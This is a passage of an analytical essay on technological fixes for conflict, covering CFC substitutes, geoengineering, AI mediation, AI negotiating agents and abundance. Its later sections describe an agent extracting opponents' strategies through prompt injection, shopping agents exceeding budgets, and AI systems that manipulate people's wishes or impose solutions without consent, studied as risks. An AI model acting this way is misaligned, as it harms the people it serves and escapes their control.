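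A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported the concessions in this compromise: developing countries got a ten-year exemption, the Soviet Union could finish the CFC plants it was building, and industrial countries could make 15% more if they exported the extra to developing countries. David Doniger, an environmental campaigner, put the real reduction at 35%, while Rowland wanted 95%. But the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave companies reason to believe the limits would hold.

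To find out whether the treaty led to research, Dugoua counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared them with counts for air pollutants that industry used in similar ways but that had no connection with ozone. The counts for the substitutes were low and flat until 1987. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group and articles by about 500%. A second statistical method, which used a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gave smaller increases of about 135% and 180%.

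Patents rose gradually after governments signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had finished their inventions earlier and kept them secret until there was a market, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed. In March 1988, company officials still thought that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

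Other writers say the technology came first. The environmental news site Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading substitute, in 1980, and argues that such alternatives made political action possible. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, add that DuPont earned little from CFCs by then and expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so a worldwide limit would create a market for the substitutes. DuPont ended up supporting the same treaty as the environmentalists.

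The two accounts are compatible. In 1987 companies knew which molecules to try, but they still had to learn how to make them cheaply, test them for toxicity and redesign equipment to use them. DuPont was willing to accept a limit because it had candidate substitutes, which the limit then made worth developing. Dugoua's figures cannot fully separate the treaty's effect from that of other events in those years. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and industry leaders expected strict American rules if they did nothing. Public alarm alone is a less likely explanation, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that had no use in consumer goods.

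A modest deal that companies believed in was enough to start research on substitutes, and that research made a stricter deal affordable. In 1990 and 1992, governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete ban and added other chemicals. Within a decade of the treaty, the production and use of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%. Negotiators might have waited a long time if they had insisted on proven substitutes first, since companies were waiting for a limit before developing them. They might also have got no treaty if they had held out for Rowland's 95%.

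The substitutes did not fully resolve the conflict. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to reduce them as well. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

One of the treaty's exemptions is also slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, because experts assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that 3.6% typically escapes. The use of these raw materials grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue at this rate, the ozone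 layer over the middle latitudes will recover in about 2073 instead of 2066.

The parties still meet to adjust the bargain. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million to help developing countries comply over the next three years. About half of that was carried over from earlier funds. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Unusual weather made this year's Antarctic ozone hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the atmosphere, still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

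### Whether hope of a fix weakens the will to agree

Climate change is a harder case because nearly every economic activity causes some emissions. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes an argument for concentrating on technology. Climate negotiators fight over who must bear the burden of cutting emissions, but according to this argument, if clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, every country will want it and there will be no burden to share.

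Solar geoengineering is a more drastic proposal. Aircraft might spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air and keep acidifying the oceans, so people would still need to cut emissions. Critics fear that the prospect of such a fix would make people less willing to cut them. Economists call this *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when protected from harm.

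Experiments have found little sign that learning about a possible technological fix for climate change makes the public less willing to reduce emissions. For *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz gave more than 650 people in Germany the chance to spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had first learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet bought more offsets than the others. They may have found the idea alarming and concluded that the climate problem must be serious.

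In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo ran a larger test with 2,284 Americans. Some read about solar geoengineering, some about climate change in general and some about an unrelated topic. The researchers measured donations to climate charities from money earned in the study, clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and plans to reduce emissions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and the results were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

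How the technology is presented may matter more. Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues (2019), in *Framing of geoengineering affects support for climate change mitigation*, found that Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions when they read that geoengineering was a major solution, because they worried less about the climate. Support also fell when they read that geoengineering would be disastrous, but not when they read that it was a small part of the solution.

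Fear of moral hazard can also do damage. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) studied this with a game in which groups had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player, the policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to ordinary measures. The others kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and often did not use it when it would have helped everyone.

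These studies are weak evidence about governments and companies. A participant who reads a page about a distant technology has little to gain from using it as an excuse. An oil producer could gain billions by doing so, and a finance minister could put off an unpopular tax. Negotiators could guard against such excuses by funding the research in the same agreement that sets binding emission cuts, so that no government gets the research funding without accepting the cuts.

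### Three rules for when a fix is likely to work

In the research model, everything depends on h, the chance of success, which people have to guess. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed some guidance in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008), an article in *Nature*. They asked why research has done so much more for vaccination than for teaching children to read. From the comparison they drew three rules, which Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, sets out:

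1. The technology must largely contain the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution. A vaccine protects a child even where the health system is badly run, while a reading method depends heavily on the teacher, the pupil and the school.
2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Doctors, parents and insurers can then act together without first settling their other disagreements.
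3. The research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines had one more than two centuries ago.

According to Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, Sarewitz thinks governments should still fund research on problems that fail these tests, but present it as a search for basic knowledge that will probably take a long time to produce benefits.

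CFC substitutes did well on all three rules. A refrigerant without chlorine spares the ozone layer no matter who uses it. Scientists can measure how much of these gases is produced and how much is in the air, and engineers already had refrigerators and a short list of molecules to try. Artificial wombs and iPS cells do worse on the second rule, because the two sides in each dispute disagree about what counts as success.

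A project can sometimes do better under the second rule if people agree on the criteria early. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* recommends consulting the people who will live with a technology well before its developers finish, because many design choices trade off one value against another. A small compromise on what the technology should do may prevent a larger dispute later about whether it worked.

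The rules are easier to state than to apply. Sarewitz and Nelson used them to argue that climate research should focus on machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-emission energy. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90%, while air capture remains expensive and removes only a tiny fraction of yearly emissions. Solar power arguably met the rules better than they thought, because it had a standard core (the panel) and a clear measure of progress (the cost per watt). Political agreement also helped. Laws such as Germany's guaranteed a price for solar electricity, which gave manufacturers a market long before panels were competitive.

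In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz conclude that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. For example, Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory or a standard core to build on. Almudi and colleagues recommend using the rules mainly to exclude unpromising routes, then pursuing several of the remaining ones in parallel.

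### Machines that help people find common ground

Technology can also make a compromise easier to reach. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which Google DeepMind researchers named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about agreement through free and equal discussion. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The system used a language model that is now several generations old.

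Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings to simulate an election and pick the winning draft. Members then criticised the winning draft, the system wrote new versions in response, and the group chose the one it liked best.

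The experiments involved 5,734 people. When members compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated its statements as clearer and fairer. After the process, members' views were about eight percentage points closer together, which on an evenly divided question is like four people in 100 changing sides. The revised statements gave critics in the minority more influence than their share of the group. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

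A preference of 56% is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive, not professionals. The participants also had little at stake. They were agreeing on a paragraph, and two people can endorse the same paragraph about immigration while disagreeing about how many visas to issue. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Its main advantage is that it can mediate for thousands of groups at once, and few towns could pay that many human mediators.

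Some of the same researchers have since tried to remove another limit, the time people must spend on the process. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write the criticisms that particular participants would have written. They found that these stand-ins could lead a group to similar statements. This would let far more people take part, but a person who never joins the discussion has no chance to change their mind. If part of the value of compromise is the respect people show by listening to each other, as Gutmann and Thompson believe, using stand-ins would lose that part.

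In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and colleagues consider the political theorist James Fishkin's claim that mass participation, serious discussion and political equality are hard to achieve together. They think AI mediation could ease that conflict, but that much work remains on reliability and fairness.

People also have to be willing to use an AI mediator. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions that either AI or humans would run. Those who heard about the AI version were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. Most of them had probably never tried an AI-run discussion, so experience might change their minds. Until then, an AI mediator may mostly attract people who already trust AI, in which case the result would not represent everyone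 else.

### Agents that bargain for people

A more ambitious proposal is to give everyone an AI agent that negotiates on their behalf. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, by Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 (an AI model made by Anthropic), argues that many deals that would benefit everyone never happen because reaching them takes too much work. People have to learn the facts, work out what they want, agree on terms and check that the others keep their word. Agents could do much of this quickly and in parallel.

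Suppose a concert venue could earn an extra £6,000 a year by closing later, and each of its 400 neighbours would accept £10 to put up with the noise. The compensation comes to £4,000, so a deal could benefit everyone. But if reaching an agreement with each neighbour costs £8 in time and paperwork, the total is £7,200 and the venue gives up. If agents reduce that cost to 50p, the total is £4,200, which leaves £1,800 to share.

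Such deals reflect the parties' unequal starting positions. In the example, the venue needs its neighbours' consent to close late. If the law already allowed late closing, the neighbours would have to pay for quiet, and they could not match the £6,000. The venue would close late in either case, as the economist Ronald Coase's theory of bargaining predicts, but the neighbours would get nothing instead of at least £4,000. A poorer person may also accept £5 for a lost night's sleep when a richer one would demand £50. Easier bargaining could therefore push noise and pollution towards poor districts, even though people there need sleep just as much.

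Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledge that the rich tend to gain more from trade, but suggest that this may be acceptable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with two units, Bob starts with one, and both double every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. This helps Bob only if the supply of what he wants can grow too, because if they both want the same house, Alice can outbid him every year.

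Some people will also have better agents than others. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, completing 186 deals. Agents that ran on a stronger model got better prices, and the people with weaker agents did not notice they were doing worse. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* warns that groups with better negotiation tools could gain an illegitimate advantage over others, and recommends making the tools widely available. Wide access would not prevent this advantage if the rich could still buy a better version.

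People also need to know that an agent is loyal and competent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents sometimes exceeded their budget or accepted unreasonable prices. Opponents can also attack an agent. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Warm agents did well, but one entrant got opponents to reveal their strategies by using *prompt injection*, text written to make another AI follow its instructions. If an agent reveals the lowest offer its owner would accept, the owner loses most of their bargaining power.

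Technology may make it easier for the parties to a compromise to trust each other to keep their promises. Ammann and Claude Opus 4.5 propose tamper-evident sensors and secure hardware that could confirm each side's compliance without exposing everything else about it. In Toby Ord's example of moral trade, such a system might show Victoria that Paul has stopped eating meat, but not whether he would have stopped anyway.

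## Whether abundance would end value conflict

When two farming regions quarrel over a river, enough extra water ends the quarrel. Some thinkers have hoped that technology could end most other conflicts by making nearly everything plentiful. Karl Marx expected a communist society to provide for people according to their needs. The philosopher G.A. Cohen asked how it could do so without forcing anyone to work, and concluded that Marx was relying on a "technological fix". With limitless abundance, people could take what they wanted from the common stock without depriving anyone else, so they would never have to decide what was fair.

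Cohen rejected abundance as a solution because nature cannot supply enough. Kandiyali, in *What Makes Communism Possible*, adds that even with unlimited goods, someone would still have to look after children, the old and the sick, work that women have mostly done. Kandiyali also cites John Rawls, who thought that even if people could live without ever having to consider anyone else's claims, this would be undesirable because they would not be aware of what a decent society requires.

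Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a weaker claim that does not depend on limitless abundance. He argues that if resources grew a thousandfold, people would still compete, but sharing the growth would usually be a better bet than fighting over it.

### When sharing beats grabbing

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) begins with two rivals who divide a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only what the other loses. For example, if each starts with 0.5 units and the stock grows by 50%, both can gain, but a rival who takes 90% of the new total leaves the other with only 0.15 units. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the same split leaves the other with 100 units, 200 times what they started with.

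Drexler measures the value of resources by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million. A rival that takes 90% of the total instead of 50% ends up with 1.8 times as much, which adds ln 1.8, or about 0.59, at any scale. The value added by growth has no upper limit. When the total grows G-fold, a rival with an equal share gains ln G, which is about 0.41 for 1.5-fold growth and 6.9 for thousandfold growth. Taking the larger share adds the same value in both cases, but a rival that tries to take it risks losing far more when growth is thousandfold.

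Drexler does not say how much risk is too much, but a simple version of his model yields a figure. Assume that an attempt to take 90% fails with probability p, and that failure means no growth at all. The grab pays if (1 − p)(ln G + ln 1.8) is greater than ln G, which is the same as

p < ln 1.8/(ln G + ln 1.8)

Other people may value resources *linearly*, so that each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. For them, the grab pays if (1 − p) × 0.9G + p × 0.5 is greater than 0.5G, which is the same as

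p < 0.4G/(0.9G − 0.5)

The table shows the risk of failure below which each kind of person would do better to grab.

| Growth in resources | Logarithmic value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 71% |
| 2.7-fold | 37% | 56% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 47% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 44% |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that technology raised average incomes by about 1% a year over the last century, which compounds to roughly the growth in the 2.7-fold row. Even if AI delivered all of that growth within a few years, a grab with a 70% chance of success would still be worthwhile. Drexler's argument needs much faster growth, such as might come from thousands of AI and robot assistants per person. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is possible but that nothing guarantees people will share it. They agree with Drexler that states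 would be wiser to cooperate where cooperation leads to abundance, but they expect that by default the United States and China will compete and perhaps sabotage each other.

Failure could also be far worse than a lack of growth. If a failed grab started a war that destroyed 99% of what each side had, someone with logarithmic values would accept a risk of failure of up to about 11% at 1.5-fold growth and 5% at thousandfold growth. Most of that restraint comes from fear of war, which would deter them even without abundance. Someone with linear values would still accept a risk of about 44% at thousandfold growth, because everything they own today is worth almost nothing compared with a share of such a large total.

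### One large decision or many small ones

Drexler points out that the logarithm is only an approximation. Most people would be much keener to double an income of $100,000 than to double a windfall of $100 million, although the two gains are equal under the formula. If so, the bonus for grabbing shrinks as the total grows, and his case is stronger than it appears from the table.

But this is true only if people judge the whole expansion from where they stand today. Drexler stresses that a series of small decisions differs from a single large one. World output has typically grown by around 3.5% a year, and at that rate a thousandfold increase takes two centuries, so no government has ever faced it as one choice. The same increase can be divided into about 17 successive increases of 50%. If rivals decide afresh before each of these, and a failed grab forfeits only the growth from that step,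 the limit stays at 59% instead of falling to 8%.

Leaders therefore have to believe in the growth before it arrives. In a 2018 talk, Drexler acknowledged that they did not, and that serious policy discussions could not start from such assumptions. He proposed that analysts prepare agreements in advance for governments to turn to once rapid growth became obvious. He thought that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would then look absurd, because the winner would gain so little. He may be right about the fish and the gas, but the states involved also care about who controls the sea.

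### Rich and still afraid

The loser's 100 units are worth having only if the winner cannot take them too. In Drexler's example, a rival with 90% of everything is nine times as rich as the other and might use that wealth to build an army. A government that fears this has a reason to seize resources first, even if it would be content with half.

Rapid growth can make states more afraid of their rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but note that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. States that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked while they still could. They see reasons to doubt that AI would prompt such an attack, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the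 two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

Drexler accepts the point. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He proposes a second technological fix for security. The same productive capacity could build defences strong enough to make attack pointless, and inspection systems could show each side that the other was not preparing to strike, without exposing either side's other secrets. If both worked, a country would not need to fear a neighbour that grew richer.

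Drexler's general argument does not settle whether defenders can get so far ahead of attackers, because that depends on the particular weapons. Timing matters too, since rivals need the defences before one of them pulls ahead but can only build them on that scale once the growth is under way.

### Rank, and how other people live

More goods cannot give everyone a higher rank. Drexler suggests that abundance could at least end poverty without changing the existing ranking. Billionaires would stay on top and build starships, while the world's poorest would have "only" orbital spacecraft. This would suit anyone who wants to keep their place, but someone at the bottom who wants to move up would be much more comfortable and no closer to the top. Drexler regards the desire for power over others as a harder problem than the desire for status, because one person can have such power only if someone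 else is subject to it.

People also disagree about how others should live, and a shortage of goods seldom causes these disagreements. Someone who thinks abortion is killing will think so at any income. The Israeli settlers and Palestinians who held sacred values became angrier when researchers added money to a peace deal, and nothing suggests that a thousand times as much money would have calmed them. Abundance can even remove a reason for tolerance. A town that puts up with a casino because it needs the jobs could close it if the town became rich.

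Some evidence suggests that wealth makes disagreements over values more prominent. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025) developed a theory in which voters give more weight to their values, relative to their material interests, as their incomes rise. In two datasets from the United States, they found that rich voters with liberal moral views were considerably more likely to vote against their economic interests than poor voters with conservative ones. They compared people within one country, so the result may not hold if everybody becomes richer at once. But it fits a simple explanation, that people with fewer money worries pay more attention to how others behave.

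### Why moral views may move further apart

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill think abundance could create moral conflicts that hardly exist today. They note that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support a vaccine.

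That agreement may not last once everybody has the vaccine. With enough technology, the first person could design lives for maximum pleasure, and everyone might end up in the same state of bliss, with few wishes. The second person would see little value in that. In a poorer world they both worked on the same hospitals, but now each could get much closer to an ideal that the other finds empty.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give two further reasons to expect less agreement. Some of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform, as when the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the US government. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and more of it could move their views further apart, just as two people walking in different directions from the same spot are close together after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. If reflection moved views at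 random, a hundred times as much of it would leave them ten times as far apart on average. Future people could also alter their own minds, or take advice from AI systems with different personalities, so even friends who start with similar views might end up with very different ones.

The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws them towards the same place. But many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and better knowledge should reduce those disagreements. Some moral arguments may also be better than others, in which case careful thinkers would tend to accept the better ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this possibility seriously but doubt it would be enough. If the correct morality turned out to be strange and demanding, people might understand it and still not want to follow it, much as many people believe they should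 give more to charity but don't.

Evidence from the recent past is mixed. The World Values Survey has found that societies tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression as they grow richer. *Convergence and Compromise* also cites a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that Western countries and the rest of the world have grown further apart over the last 40 years on questions such as divorce and homosexuality. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not checked that study, and the choice of questions could affect the result. In any case, all these societies are poor compared with the future ones the paper discusses, and they lack the technology to redesign minds.

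### Dividing the galaxies

People who disagree about the best use of the universe can divide it. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, most people have ordinary moral views and want a flourishing society for beings like themselves. A smaller group, the total utilitarians, want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians. Each group would lose almost nothing, because the majority care little about distant galaxies and the Milky Way is a tiny part of the reachable universe.

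This is moral trade on a very large scale, and abundance makes it easier. As total resources grow, a smaller fraction of them is enough to satisfy people with modest aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that giving such people nearly everything they want would take only a small share of resources, and that others should do so. This is the best argument for Drexler's side, since it doesn't require anyone's moral views to change.

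The two sides can also look for what Moorhouse and MacAskill call *hybrid goods*, which use the same resources to serve both moralities. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could build a society of people who are both blissful and wise. If that society gave each group 90% of what it could get from a society designed for it alone, both would do much better than if they split the resources evenly and got 50% each.

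These bargains work less well between two groups with linear values. Each wants as many galaxies as possible, so it values the distant ones as much as the near ones. If both aims are very specific, a mixture of the two may be almost worthless to both groups. Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. Two people who think worship is the most important thing in the universe, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods.

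Much therefore depends on how common linear values would be. They are rare now, partly because most people's wants concern their own lives, and one person can use only a limited number of houses. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to change with extreme wealth. They think that once people have satisfied the wants that have a limit, they will spend what is left on wants that don't, such as a longer life, more copies of themselves or a bigger collection of galaxies than anyone else has. Growth would then move people from the table's logarithmic column to its linear one, where the case for sharing is much weaker.

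The extra wealth might not go to good causes either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Forethought, the research organisation that published their essay, has since offered a more hopeful account of people with linear values. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person would most like to fill their galaxy with simulated copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about. They all also value civilisations of happy people, but only a thousandth as much per galaxy.

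If a million owners each act alone, each gets their own galaxy of copies, worth 1 to them. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, for a total of 1,000. By comparison, two owners with linear values who trade hybrid goods can at most double what they have, since the best possible result is that both galaxies are perfect for both of them. A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal for a hundred different moralities at once.

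The plan's weakness is that each person does even better by letting the others contribute. Someone who keeps their own galaxy for copies while everyone else cooperates gets 1 from the copies and 999.999 from the other galaxies, or almost 1,001 in all. If everyone reasons this way, each gets only 1. A contract that takes effect only when everyone signs would remove the temptation, but a single owner could then block it by refusing. If only 90% had to sign, each owner could hope to be among the 10% who don't. Forethought also considers that people might change their own values so that nobody could ask them to contribute.

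Governments already solve this problem with taxes, and Forethought thinks they would probably have to do so again. It also recommends spreading power widely, because a dictator who owned all million galaxies would have nobody to trade with. He would fill them with copies of himself, since he values the alternative a thousand times less.

But taxes bring back an older conflict, because a majority could make everyone pay for something that the minority thinks worthless, such as vast nature reserves in space, or wrong, such as excessive punishment of criminals. It could also ban things that only a minority wants, as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs. People with unusual aims might then be worse off than in a world where every owner did as they pleased. The scheme also depends on people sharing some aim, which Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt. And if people divide their spending in fixed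 proportions between private and shared aims, as many seem to do now, a better bargain would not lead them to spend more on the shared ones.

### Threats

Extortion could wipe out whatever people gain from trade. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. If the animal lover gives in, the resources go to something the animal lover considers worthless. If the animal lover refuses and the other person carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Either way, the animal lover would have been better off if the two had never met, which cannot happen with a voluntary trade.

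Even a few such threats might do enormous harm. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. Someone who gives good and bad equal weight would then score the future at 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. Someone who thinks bad things matter a hundred times as much would score it at 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than nothing. Abundance does not reduce this danger, because it also gives people who make threats more resources to threaten with. People who pool their resources for a shared aim may also become easier targets, since one threat can then reach all of them.

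Laws against extortion are the obvious remedy, and nearly every country has them, but Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that these laws do not cover every threat that could make the future worse. They add that the line may be hard to draw, because it is not always clear whether someone is threatening harm or merely declining to do a favour. They say they have not studied the problem closely, and that other researchers have published little on it because discussing threats might encourage them. Their worry is therefore a serious possibility, but there is no good estimate of how likely it is.

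### Bargaining before the wealth arrives

If abundance changes what people want, the timing of a bargain matters. Under Nash's rule, a bargain over distant galaxies made today could satisfy many people with ordinary comforts and security, leaving most of the universe for those with larger ambitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that once everyone was rich, the same people would have all the comforts they wanted and would ask for galaxies too. People today also don't know which moral views they would reach after long reflection, so they might find it easier to agree on a fair procedure now than after discovering which side they were on.

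People who agree early to give up a share of the universe in exchange for comfort may later feel that they sold it for very little, like someone who signs away the mineral rights to a farm before anyone finds oil. People not yet born would have had no say in the bargain. To allow for this, the parties could divide only a small part of the resources at first and keep the rest in reserve, but they would then have to trust whoever guards the reserve.

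## Why an AI system might change the world instead of mediating

All these bargains need the parties' agreement, but an AI system powerful enough to create such wealth could also end many conflicts without asking for it.

Human mediators usually follow a rule against imposing a solution on the parties, which reflects a common view of their job described in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026). Developers could train an AI system to follow the same rule. If they instead score it on results, such as how satisfied everyone is at the end, reaching an agreement is only one of many ways to get a high score.

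The more a system can do, the more alternatives to agreement it has. A system that can only send messages has little choice but to talk to the parties, while one that can also design machines and direct construction can look for a solution that doesn't need their agreement. Suppose each alternative independently has a one-in-ten chance of scoring higher than the best settlement. With ten alternatives, the chance that at least one beats the settlement is 65%, and with fifty it is more than 99%. Faster computers also shorten the search for a technical solution, but people still need weeks to talk through a dispute. Weinberg preferred engineering to persuasion for much the same reason, and that reason becomes stronger as engineering gets faster.

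### A toy case

This toy case uses invented numbers. One group in a town holds concerts in the main square, and another wants quiet evenings. An AI system has to choose the option with the highest total satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10 for each group. It can do one of three things:

- Mediate. The groups agree to concerts every other evening, and each scores 6.
- Rebuild the square around a soundproof concert hall. Each group scores 9.
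- Allow concerts every evening, and send the quiet-loving residents personalised messages until they love the music. Each group then scores 10, but by their original wishes the quiet-loving residents would score only 1.

The hall would also destroy a street market, worth 4 points to each group, that nobody thought to include in the score.

| Option | Total by people's wishes afterwards | Total by their original wishes | Original wishes, counting the market |
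|---|---|---|---|
| Mediated compromise | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Rebuilt square | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Altered wishes | 20 | 11 | 11 |

An AI system's choice would depend on how it is scored. A system scored on satisfaction afterwards would change what the residents want. One scored on their original wishes would rebuild the square, and one whose score included the market would mediate.

The system could have discovered both problems by asking people before it acted. The quiet-loving residents would refuse the messages, which would lower their score from 6 to 1 when judged by their present wishes. Anyone who saw the plans for the hall could ask where the market would go. Without the market, each group would score 5, so both would turn down the hall and keep the compromise. If people can refuse a plan that conflicts with their values, nobody has to foresee every value and put a number on it.

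Asking works only if the system does it at the right time, because after the messages the same residents would say they were delighted. The system also has to ask the right people, and it might leave out stallholders from outside the town. If the hall did no harm to the market, one resident could also deprive the town of 6 points by refusing to agree without a personal payment.

### Wishes that a system can influence

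Developers usually represent a person's wishes as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and assume that it stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets the system's actions change the reward function.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one 100. By the third step, showing them has a higher total than doing nothing, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does best by making him a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob wanted never to see such material, even if he came to like it.

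Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could fit a case where the influence seems good, such as a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them. The numbers alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a change in someone's wishes is acceptable.

They then compared eight definitions of *alignment*, which here means acting on a person's wishes when those wishes can change. Each has a flaw.

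| Definition | What the system aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's wishes at that moment | Making wishes easier to satisfy pays off, as with Bob |
| Final reward | A good verdict on the whole period, by the person's wishes at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Satisfaction of the wishes the person had at the start | People can get stuck with views they would have outgrown, or become miserable |
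| Natural shifts | Satisfaction of the wishes the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve their wishes, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfaction at each moment, provided wishes develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Satisfaction at the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
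| Privileged reward | Satisfaction of one set of wishes that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | A result at least as good as having no system, by every set of wishes the person might come to have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

The initial-reward method protected the quiet-loving residents in the toy case, but it fails elsewhere. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every later step at −10.

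ParetoUD works like a bargain among all the people Bob might become, in which each can veto any action and the fallback is to do nothing. The original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, so the system does nothing. This rule is safe, but it would also prevent a great deal of useful help. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept such caution or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

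Later researchers have tried to say which changes are acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) deals with people whose moral judgements shift over time. It suggests that a system should follow a change that reflects a well-formed preference, but perhaps ignore one that happens because the person has stopped weighing all the information. To tell the two kinds of change apart, designers need to know what caused them.

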